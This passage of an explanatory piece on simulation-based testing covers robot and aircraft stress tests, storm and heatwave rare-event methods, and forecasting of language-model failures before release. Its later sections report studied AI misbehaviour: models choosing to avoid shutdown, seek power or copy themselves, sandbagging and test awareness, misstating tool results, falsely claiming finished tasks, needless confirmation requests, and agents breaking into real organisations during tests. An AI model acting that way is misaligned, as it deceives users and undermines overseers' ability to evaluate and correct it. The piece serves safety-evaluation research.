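| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 40 | 0.80 | 4.7 points | 107 |
| 6 of 40 | 0.69 | 5.9 points | 69 |
| 10 of 40 | 0.47 | 7.7 points | 40 |
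| 16 of 40 | 0.13 | 9.9 points | 25 |

In the third row, the simulator gives the right outcome in three quarters of the scenes but does not improve the estimate. In the last row, using the simulator is equivalent to discarding 15 of the 40 real trials. A related method, control variates, uses the measured correlation to give a poor simulator less weight. But Badithela and colleagues warn that the method's usual confidence intervals may miss the true value too often when there are few real trials.

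The correlation in this calculation also differs from those in the earlier comparisons of simulators, which use the average scores of several policies. This one uses the scores of a single policy on individual scenes. A simulator can rank policies perfectly by their averages and still be poor at predicting which scenes a given policy will fail.

Badithela and colleagues tried SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a simulated copy of each object from a photograph and added up to 2,100 more from an existing collection of simulated objects. Each estimate used 60 paired tests. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for results such as grasping an object but failing to release it in the right place.

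| Policy | Average real score | Average simulated score, same objects | Correlation | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only to pick up a tomato | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose policy without the hardest position | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | None |

In the last case, adding simulations could not help. The policy almost always succeeded in reality, so the real outcomes hardly varied, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. The paired differences therefore varied about twice as much as the real scores. The paper describes this as a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large, but the simulated average was only 5 points off.

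Savings of 20 to 25% are modest considering the work of building the simulator. Based on the variances alone, we would expect a saving of nearly half in the first case. The actual saving is smaller at least partly because SureSim guarantees its confidence intervals even for small samples, and the correction makes those intervals wider.

The guarantee also requires the paired scenes to be a random sample of all the scenes, which was not quite true here. The extra objects came from a different collection, and Badithela and colleagues could only remove those unlike any of the real ones. For the general-purpose policy with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the copies of real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The formula attributes this difference to chance in which scenes were paired and gives a lower estimate, about 0.78, than the average of 0.83 in the real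 trials. If the extra objects were in fact harder, 0.78 is an estimate for a different set of objects from the one used in the real trials.

### Errors that an average hides

A simulator can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a few situations. For example, a company might use a language model to imitate the people it would otherwise survey. The model's answers could be close to those people's answers on most questions but far off on the one that decides whether to launch a product. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025) therefore estimates how the error varies across questions. For any given percentage, its quantile curve gives a level that the simulator's error stays below on at least that percentage of questions.

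A survey measures the population's real average answer only approximately. For each past question, the method therefore calculates a confidence interval for the real average and assumes the value in it that makes the simulator's error largest. Suppose answers run from −1 to 1, the average of 500 surveyed people is 0.10, and the average of the simulated people is 0.30. The interval runs from about 0 to 0.20, so the simulator's error could be as large as 0.30.

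The tester does this for every past question and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If her intervals are right 87% of the time, she finds a limit that holds for 90% of questions by taking the error about 91% of the way up the list. She has to go past 90% because some of the intervals will have missed the real average. If she has many past questions and the new one comes from the same population of questions, its error will be below this limit with a probability of about 90% or more. She doesn't need to know how the simulator works to use this method.

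Iyengar and colleagues tested it on 235 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in 64 countries about subjects such as politics, security and migration. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3) each answered every question 200 times while playing people who differed in age, education and other traits. For comparison, the researchers simulated people who answered at random.

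All four models did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions but had large errors on the rest. GPT-4o had the lowest errors throughout. GPT-5 mini was close behind except on a few questions, a difference that an average could easily hide. On another dataset, several models did worse than random answers.

The survey has up to 96,220 respondents per question, so the researchers could also check the method against nearly exact averages. The method's error limits were far too high with 50 people per question but much closer to the actual errors with 500 or more.

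### Where there are no pairs

Iyengar and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't cover distribution shift. SureSim's doesn't either, since it requires paired real and simulated results from the conditions being estimated. Testers can't collect those pairs where the real test can't be run, which is where they most need a simulator. The Google DeepMind team could check its simulator's prediction by putting a real toy penguin on the table, but a forecaster can't create a storm stronger than any on record to check a simulated one.

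Using a measured correction beyond the range of the pairs is therefore an extrapolation, and the tester has to defend it like any other. In the comparison of three simulators, VLA-Arena's ranking was perfect with reworded instructions but unreliable under changed lighting, so a tester who had checked only reworded instructions would have been wrong to trust it under changed lighting.

The developer can at least measure how the simulator's error changes within the known range. Suppose a warehouse robot's real success rate is 2 points below the simulated one on dry floors and 5 points below on damp floors. Before using the simulator for ice, she could predict a gap of about 8 points on wet floors and then run the real test there. If the gap is 20 points, the simulator is probably missing something about how wheels slip, and she should not use it for ice until she finds out what. If the gap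 is 8 points, she has some evidence that the error grows steadily. She still has to argue from the physics of tyres that the trend continues on ice, because she has no real results from ice to compare with the simulated ones.

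## Stress testing and estimating rare failures

Even without real results, the developer of the warehouse robot can run it on simulated ice. If the robot slides off the loading dock, she has found a danger worth looking into. This is a stress test, a test in conditions chosen because they are severe or likely to cause failure. The test doesn't tell her how often the robot will slide off the dock, because she doesn't know how often the floor will freeze.

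Finding conditions that break a system and estimating how often it will break require different methods. A tester searching for failures deliberately picks cases likely to cause them, so the share of her tests that fail does not estimate how often the system will fail in use. She can estimate that rate by sampling cases as they occur in use, but then she may never see a rare failure.

### Scenarios from experts, and from the failure backwards

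Many stress tests start with a list of scenarios written by experts. A driving instructor might suggest a child running out from behind a bus, and banking supervisors describe a severe recession and ask whether each bank would survive it. Experts know about near misses that no dataset records. But they mostly list failures they already expect, and each scenario tests only one version of events. A car that brakes for a running child may not brake for one who runs, stops and runs again. The tester can systematically vary a few quantities in a scenario, but there are soon too many combinations to test.

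She can also start from the failure and work out what conditions would cause it. For example, the robot that brakes 68 cm from the edge of the dock stops in time at its usual 2 m/s unless the friction coefficient μ is below 0.3. By the same braking formula, at 2.5 m/s it goes over whenever μ is below 0.47. So the robot will go over on a damp floor (μ of 0.45) if its speed sensor also reads 20% too low, showing 2 m/s when the robot is moving at 2.5 m/s. Either condition alone would leave it at least 15 cm short of the edge, so testing them one at a time would miss this failure.

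Working backwards by hand is possible here because one formula connects the causes to the failure. In most systems, thousands of steps of software lie between them, so testers let a computer do the searching, usually in a simulator. (The Google DeepMind team also used its video simulator to look for unsafe robot behaviour.)

### Adaptive stress testing

A computer searching for failures can easily find ones that no driving software could avoid, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes a search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. In an example from *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), a car approaches a crosswalk at 40 km/h, and a pedestrian begins to cross when the car is 35 metres away.

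1. The tester builds a simulator that contains the system under test and whatever can disturb it. Here the disturbances are the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors.
2. She gives every possible disturbance a probability, based on data or expert knowledge. A steady walk is likely and a sudden sprint is not.
3. A search program chooses the disturbances at each time step, and the car's software reacts to them.
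4. When the run ends, the program receives a total reward. It repeats this many times and learns which disturbances lead to higher totals.

The reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance
- at the end, a fixed bonus R if there was a collision
- at the end, −d if there was none, where d is the distance by which the car missed the pedestrian

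Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely run that ends in a collision gets the highest total of all such runs. Suppose one collision needs three unusual movements with a probability of 0.1 each. Its logarithms add up to −6.9. Another needs two ordinary movements with a probability of 0.5 each and one extreme movement with a probability of 0.0001, and its logarithms add up to −10.6. The program will select the first because its total is higher.

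The bonus has to be large. If R were 0, a run of three ordinary movements in which the car missed by 3 metres would score −2.1 − 3 = −5.1 and beat both collisions. The miss distance is there to guide the search, because without it the program could not tell a near miss from a run in which the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. (The general formula that Koren and colleagues print subtracts the log-probability instead of adding it. Taken literally, this would reward unlikely disturbances.)

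### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

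The researchers took the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres from a statistical model fitted to radar records of US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. ACAS X came as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not read, so the search program controlled the simulator's random-number generator instead. Replaying the same random numbers reproduced an encounter exactly, which also let the developers examine each failure.

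The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one typical failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and the system told them all to climb or descend at the same rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were fixing it in both ACAS X and TCAS.

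The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search was designed to make near-collisions more common. In almost six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700, which is about a thousandth of the rate with the search. The search also can't show that an encounter is safe. In the other 82 encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the program may have failed to find one.

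The same kind of search can compare two systems. The researchers ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program for near-collisions that happened with one system but not the other. They searched from 2,700 starting positions for each direction of the comparison, and found 28 sequences that led to a near-collision only with ACAS X and 39 that did so only with TCAS. Some of the 28 happened because ACAS X waits longer before warning pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The search identified these situations where ACAS X did worse, although large random simulations had already shown that it was safer overall.

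Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of failures, because every other failure is at most as likely. If the search found the most likely failure, its probability is an upper limit for each failure sequence, but not for the total probability of failure. For example, a million different sequences with a probability of one in a billion each add up to one in a thousand.

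### Turning an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one

Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator as a black box and learns by trial and error. If the simulator is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how each input affects the outcome, the tester can instead work backwards from the outcome, as *Gray Swan Factory* does for storms.

In 2012, Hurricane Sandy made a unique westward turn and struck the East Coast of the United States. Hurricane Fiona, in 2022, followed a more usual path north to Canada. Hakim and Agrawal asked how little they would have to change the weather two days before Fiona's landfall to send it to the same place as Sandy. They used NeuralGCM, which combines the equations of the atmosphere with a neural network that makes small corrections. Their program tried to minimise

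(forecast − target)² + α × (average squared change to the starting weather)

The forecast here is a measure of air pressure at a point near Sandy's landfall, and the target is an extremely low value. The penalty α keeps the starting weather close to the real weather, and a small additional term suppresses noise. The program ran the forecast, calculated which changes to the starting weather would reduce the total, made a small change in that direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. This is gradient descent, which also trains neural networks. The storm moved to the target location in about the first 200 rounds, then grew stronger.

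The final storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy and 976 for the same model's forecast of Fiona from the real starting weather. The most important changes were outside the hurricane. When the researchers kept only the changes to the surrounding weather, the pressure still fell to 954 hPa, but when they kept only the changes to the hurricane, the hurricane stayed close to its usual path. The surrounding changes shifted a trough in the jet stream (a southward dip of cold air), which then merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes also turned into storms like Sandy under the same settings, with pressures from 922 to 936 hPa.

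The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. It put Fiona at 976 hPa when the real storm was at about 930 to 935, so the hurricane may have seemed unimportant only because of the model. Finer versions of the same model still produced a storm of 927 to 929 hPa from the altered starting weather. Hakim and Agrawal recommend checking the result with a traditional high-resolution model.

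### Who decides what is plausible

How extreme the storm became depended on a number that the researchers chose.

| Penalty on changing the starting weather | Lowest pressure (hPa) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 896 |
| Standard setting | 919 |
| 5 times the standard | 940 |
| 10 times the standard | 950 |
| So large that nothing changes | 976 |

Hakim and Agrawal call the choice of setting arbitrary and leave it to the user. Depending on the setting, an emergency planner could get a storm weaker than Sandy or much stronger, and the method gives her no basis for choosing.

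The aircraft study used its radar model to judge which encounters were plausible. A model fitted mostly to ordinary flights is least reliable for the manoeuvres that such a search tends to select, so this approach is less objective than it looks. Several near-collisions happened because an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. The model also produced probability densities, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one encounter. These can be used to rank encounters roughly, but they are not probabilities and cannot be compared with an accident rate.

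So people overruled the model, and they may well have been right. But developers have a motive to call an embarrassing failure unrealistic. A tester can guard against this by having someone other than the developers write down, before the search, which events will count as plausible.

When nobody has observed the whole event, the tester can often check its parts. In the storm made from Fiona, the air in the trough reached −22 °C at a height of about 5.5 km. The coldest reading from a weather balloon at Wallops Island in Virginia for that date and hour, in records going back to 1963, is −21 °C. The trough is therefore only slightly colder than the record for the time of year. Hakim and Agrawal suggest estimating the storm's probability from how often a hurricane coincides with such a trough. That requires knowing whether the two tend to occur together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they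 are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, but if the same weather pattern causes both, it could be close to 1 in 100.

Testers can sometimes decide whether to fix a failure without knowing its probability. The conflicting messages between three aircraft were worth fixing however rare they were, because the system was doing the wrong thing. To prevent the sudden dives, however, ACAS X would have to intervene earlier, which would mean more unnecessary alerts on ordinary flights. Developers need some idea of how often pilots dive like that to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

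### When nothing has failed yet

The simplest estimate of a rare failure rate comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

After N trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials. This approximation is slightly too high for small N. For the engineer's 12 stops at about 71 km/h, it gives 25%, while the exact formula gives the 22% quoted earlier. A single failure in the N trials raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

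The trials have to be independent draws from the conditions the bound is meant to cover. None of the 1,000 forecasts that Hakim and Agrawal started from randomly altered weather came close to their extreme storm, which suggests that at most about 0.3% of such alterations would produce it. This figure isn't an estimate for real hurricanes, because the atmosphere doesn't vary the way the random alterations did.

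For driverless cars, the bound leads to enormous distances. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, compared such cars with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

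without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths, which left an upper bound of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 200 times the human rate.

A fleet would have to drive much further to measure the death rate than to put an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20% of its true value. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. About 4 million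 miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the claim that testing takes billions of miles. He calculates that data from millions of miles are typically enough to validate a fleet against a target for fatal crashes, though Sweden would require 1.9 billion miles because so few of its human drivers have fatal crashes. Part of the disagreement may be about what testing has to demonstrate, since RAND's figure for a fleet with no deaths is also in the millions, at 275 million miles. A much lower figure on the same criterion requires an extra assumption, for example that deaths fall in proportion to injuries.

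All these figures assume that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later, and that the software stays the same. If developers update it every month, they have to either start counting again or argue that the old miles still apply.

### Importance sampling

A tester can reduce the number of trials by testing rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a driverless car's encounters with pedestrians happens in freezing fog. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters in fog, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them. Foggy encounters then contribute

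(1 / 10,000) × (20 / 1,000) = 2 collisions per million encounters

To see 20 such collisions by sampling encounters at random, she would have to simulate about 10 million.

This is a simple case of importance sampling. In general, the tester draws cases x from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, and weights each by

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is how often the case occurs in use. If half of 2,000 simulated encounters are in fog, each of those has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. The 20 collisions then count as 0.004 collisions in 2,000 encounters, which is again 2 per million.

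With 20 observed collisions, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 1 to 3 per million for fog's contribution, and more simulations would narrow it. But if fog's true share is 1 in 1,000 instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the contribution is 20 per million, and no number of simulations will reveal the mistake. The tester has to get the share from weather records, and she may not know it if the car is going to a new city or the climate is changing. Any error in the simulated collision rate affects the estimate in the same way.

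The calculation also covers only the fog. Suppose the other 1,000 encounters, in ordinary weather, went without a collision. The upper bound on the collision rate for those is 3 in 1,000, which is 1,500 times as large as the estimate for fog. To lower that bound to 2 per million, the tester would need about 1.5 million ordinary encounters without a collision. A careful study of the worst conditions therefore can't put a tight bound on the total risk without strong evidence about the ordinary ones.

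### Sampling rare heatwaves

It can be hard to tell which cases to favour, because a weather pattern that will lead to a record heatwave in four weeks may look unremarkable today. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned weather model to pick out the cases likely to lead to extremes and a physics-based climate model to run them.

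The researchers start 400 simulations of the same summer on 2 July, with slightly different starting conditions. Every five days, the learned model makes 100 quick forecasts from each simulation of how hot the first week of August will be in one region, such as France. Later in July, the program starts copying the simulations with hotter forecasts and stopping some of those with cooler ones, keeping the total at 400. It alters the copies slightly so that they develop differently.

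When the program splits a simulation into four copies, each copy gets a quarter of the original's weight in the final estimate. Suppose 40 of the 400 simulations end in an extreme heatwave, and each of those 40 has a weight of 0.001. The estimated probability of an extreme heatwave is then 40 × 0.001 / 400, or 1 in 10,000 summers.

The researchers chose PlaSim, a simple climate model, because it needed little enough computing to run 50,000 times without any selection, which gave them results to check their method against. With 400 simulations, their method gave accurate frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once in 50,000 years. With 400 ordinary simulations, the frequencies were accurate only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often. An older selection rule, which copies the simulations that are hottest at the moment, missed the way the worst heatwaves develop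 and falsely suggested that temperatures had an upper limit.

When the researchers ran the learned model 50,000 times on its own, it got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves that happen about once a decade. It was still useful for selecting simulations, because it only had to rank them roughly. Its forecasts affect the method's efficiency, while the temperatures in the final estimate come from the physics-based model.

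By most measures, the method cut the computing needed for heatwaves that occur once in 10,000 years by a factor of more than 100. In France, the gain in precision peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues say they have not examined how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves match those of the real atmosphere. Their answer is accurate for the simulator, but there is no 50,000-year record of temperature readings to compare it with.

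### Rare behaviour in language models

Similarly, a language model's developer might test 1,000 queries before release, while users will send billions. If none of the 1,000 produces a harmful answer, the bound of 3/N still allows up to 3 harmful answers per 1,000 queries, or 3 million per billion.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that the model refuses today might get a harmful answer on one try in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by asking the same query many times. She can calculate the chance of one particular sentence as the answer directly from the probabilities that the model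 gives to each word. Two queries that both failed to produce a harmful answer in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities.

The next step is to see how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. Let p be a query's elicitation probability, and give it the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls along a straight line. For the score that only 1 in n queries exceeds,

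ln(1/n) = aψ + b

with a negative. Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and converting back to probabilities gives

−ln p(n) = C × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor. The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. As a simpler example, suppose the highest probability is 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the factor is 0.75.

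| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | about 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | about 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | about 0.05 |

With 100,000 queries, the developer should expect at least one that produces the harmful answer about once in 50 tries. If she had simply assumed that the probability keeps growing tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, she would have predicted 0.1 at 100,000 and certainty at a million. (The paper's own solution for ψ has ln n − b where the line before it requires ln n + b. With the printed sign, this example would give a probability of about 99% at 100,000 queries instead of 2%.)

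The total risk depends on all the queries, not only the one most likely to get a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, no single query looks dangerous, but there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a harmful answer. Testers can estimate this combined risk from the same fitted tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 of the queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the harmful behaviour was producing one specific sentence, because calculating the probability of that takes little computation.

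The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed very badly. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of about a factor of 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the developer will release a model believing that it is safer than it is. Since about a third of the line fit's forecasts were still too low, a cautious developer would want to add a safety margin.

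In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each query at least 100 times and counted every answer that contained a key piece of information, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Forecasts of the highest probability that any query would produce such an answer were off by an average of 17 percentage points. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

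They also tried the method on behaviour that no user asks for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. It then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 points where that probability had stayed below 50% throughout the test. A developer needs the forecast in those cases, because in the others she has already seen the problem. A model's answers in a quiz may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

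A developer can also use the forecasts to plan a search for failures. Suppose her budget covers either 50,000 attack queries from a cheap model or 5,000 from a better one. The researchers extrapolated from a few hundred queries of each kind and picked the more successful option 63% of the time. Always choosing the option that won more often overall would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the researchers were right 79% of the time.

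### More queries of the same kind

The forecast extrapolates from a small number of test queries to a large number of later ones, and assumes that both come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it does not handle a distribution shift, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Suppose someone discovers a new trick after release that gets a harmful answer half the time, and soon 1 in 10,000 queries uses it. Among 100,000 queries, about ten will use the trick and about five will get a harmful answer. The developer in the example expected the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query to be 0.02, but it is 0.5. None of her 1,000 test queries used the trick, so she could not have predicted this from their scores, even by fitting the line more precisely.

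The same can happen without any shift. If 1 in 10,000 queries already used the trick during testing, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. The line describes the tail only if the same sorts of query produce the highest scores both in the test and later.

The experiments also stopped at 500,000 queries, and the researchers could check the forecasts only because they had generated the larger sets themselves. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, twice as many as the most they tried. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as real queries arrive. That would make the forecast less vulnerable to shift, but the new data would come too late to inform the decision whether to release the model.

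## Predicting a language model's behaviour before release

Before release, developers have no queries from the new model's users, but they do have queries sent to their previous model. OpenAI has built a test that uses the new model to replay past conversations, and has published a comparison of the test's forecasts with what happened after release.

### Why language models are harder to test

Unlike a weather model, a language model may respond differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model might behave better because it expects someone to read its answer, or worse because it concludes that the database it is deleting isn't real. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities.

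Users also change what they ask for when the product changes, whereas a new forecasting model doesn't change the weather. Once a chatbot can edit files, people start asking it to, but the developer's existing records contain few such requests.

Finally, a test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. An agent that can run code and send emails may delete real data or email real people during a test of whether it would do so. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The same year, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

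### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI published its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the steps. Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI wants to know how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave there after release.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. In one conversation, a user has asked about hotel prices in Lisbon and then writes, "So what's that for six nights?"
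2. They keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
3. GPT-5.4 writes the next answer, in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible. The conversation stops there, because there is no user to reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Another language model then grades each answer against a fixed description of every known kind. If it flags 20 of 100,000 answers for inventing facts, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
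5. The researchers freeze the forecasts and the graders' instructions.
6. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

The messages are a random sample of ordinary use, so the share of bad answers is a forecast of how often users will see them. Testers also don't have to guess which questions will cause trouble.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The data came only from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden or harmful content, such as hateful abuse, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers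 forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 without seeing the actual rates, and applied the method retrospectively to two earlier releases.

### How good the forecasts were

The table shows four of the 20 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
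| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, but wrongly predicted that invented facts would become half as common; they became more common. The worst error was for the behaviour in the last row, which the researchers call calculator hacking and which occurred 21 times as often as forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the real rate is 10.

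A simpler method to compare this with is testing each model on a set of hard prompts, which OpenAI does in its published safety reports. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They cover nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where none of the models gave a forbidden answer to any hard prompt, so the prompts could not show a change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, which is little better than guessing.

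The other alternative is to assume that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Over all 20 kinds, the simulation did no better on average than this assumption. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. This comparison has the same problem as scoring weather models only on record-breaking days, because it selects cases by their outcome. The old rate is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11 kinds.

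Before releasing a model, a developer knows the forecast but not the real rate, so selecting cases by the forecast is fairer. According to the paper's rounded figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast was closer than the old rate to the real rate for four of those eight.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates over three releases. A high correlation is to be expected, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old rates.

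The published GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but the researchers made them after the model's release. They had registered a first set on 6 March, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the published set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The first set showed no overall gain over the old rates either.

The researchers all worked for the company whose models they tested, and they used private conversations that outsiders cannot examine. To their credit, they published two corrections, made after they had seen the results, that each weakened the case for their method.

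### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model was in use. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could tell these causes apart by using it to replay its own conversations. If the misbehaviour rate in that replay differs from the rate in real use by more than chance would explain, the simulated environment caused the difference.

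Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 30 per 100,000. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 12, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 10. The environment has lowered the rate by a factor of 2.5 and the older conversations by a further factor of 1.2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. The two errors can also partly cancel. If the older conversations had given 36, the forecast would have been too high by a factor of only 1.2, although the simulation was poor in both respects.

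The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. Changes in the conversations had a smaller effect, but these models were released within months of one another and had similar abilities. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden gain in a model's abilities.

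A developer can measure the environment's error before release by having the current model answer its own past conversations again. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2. OpenAI then simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answering the same kind of conversations and compared the results, so that any error common to both simulations would largely cancel. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that harmful answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

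OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because it had changed the simulation so much that the figures were no longer comparable. If OpenAI keeps changing the method between releases, it cannot build up a record of the method's accuracy.

### Whether the model recognises the replay

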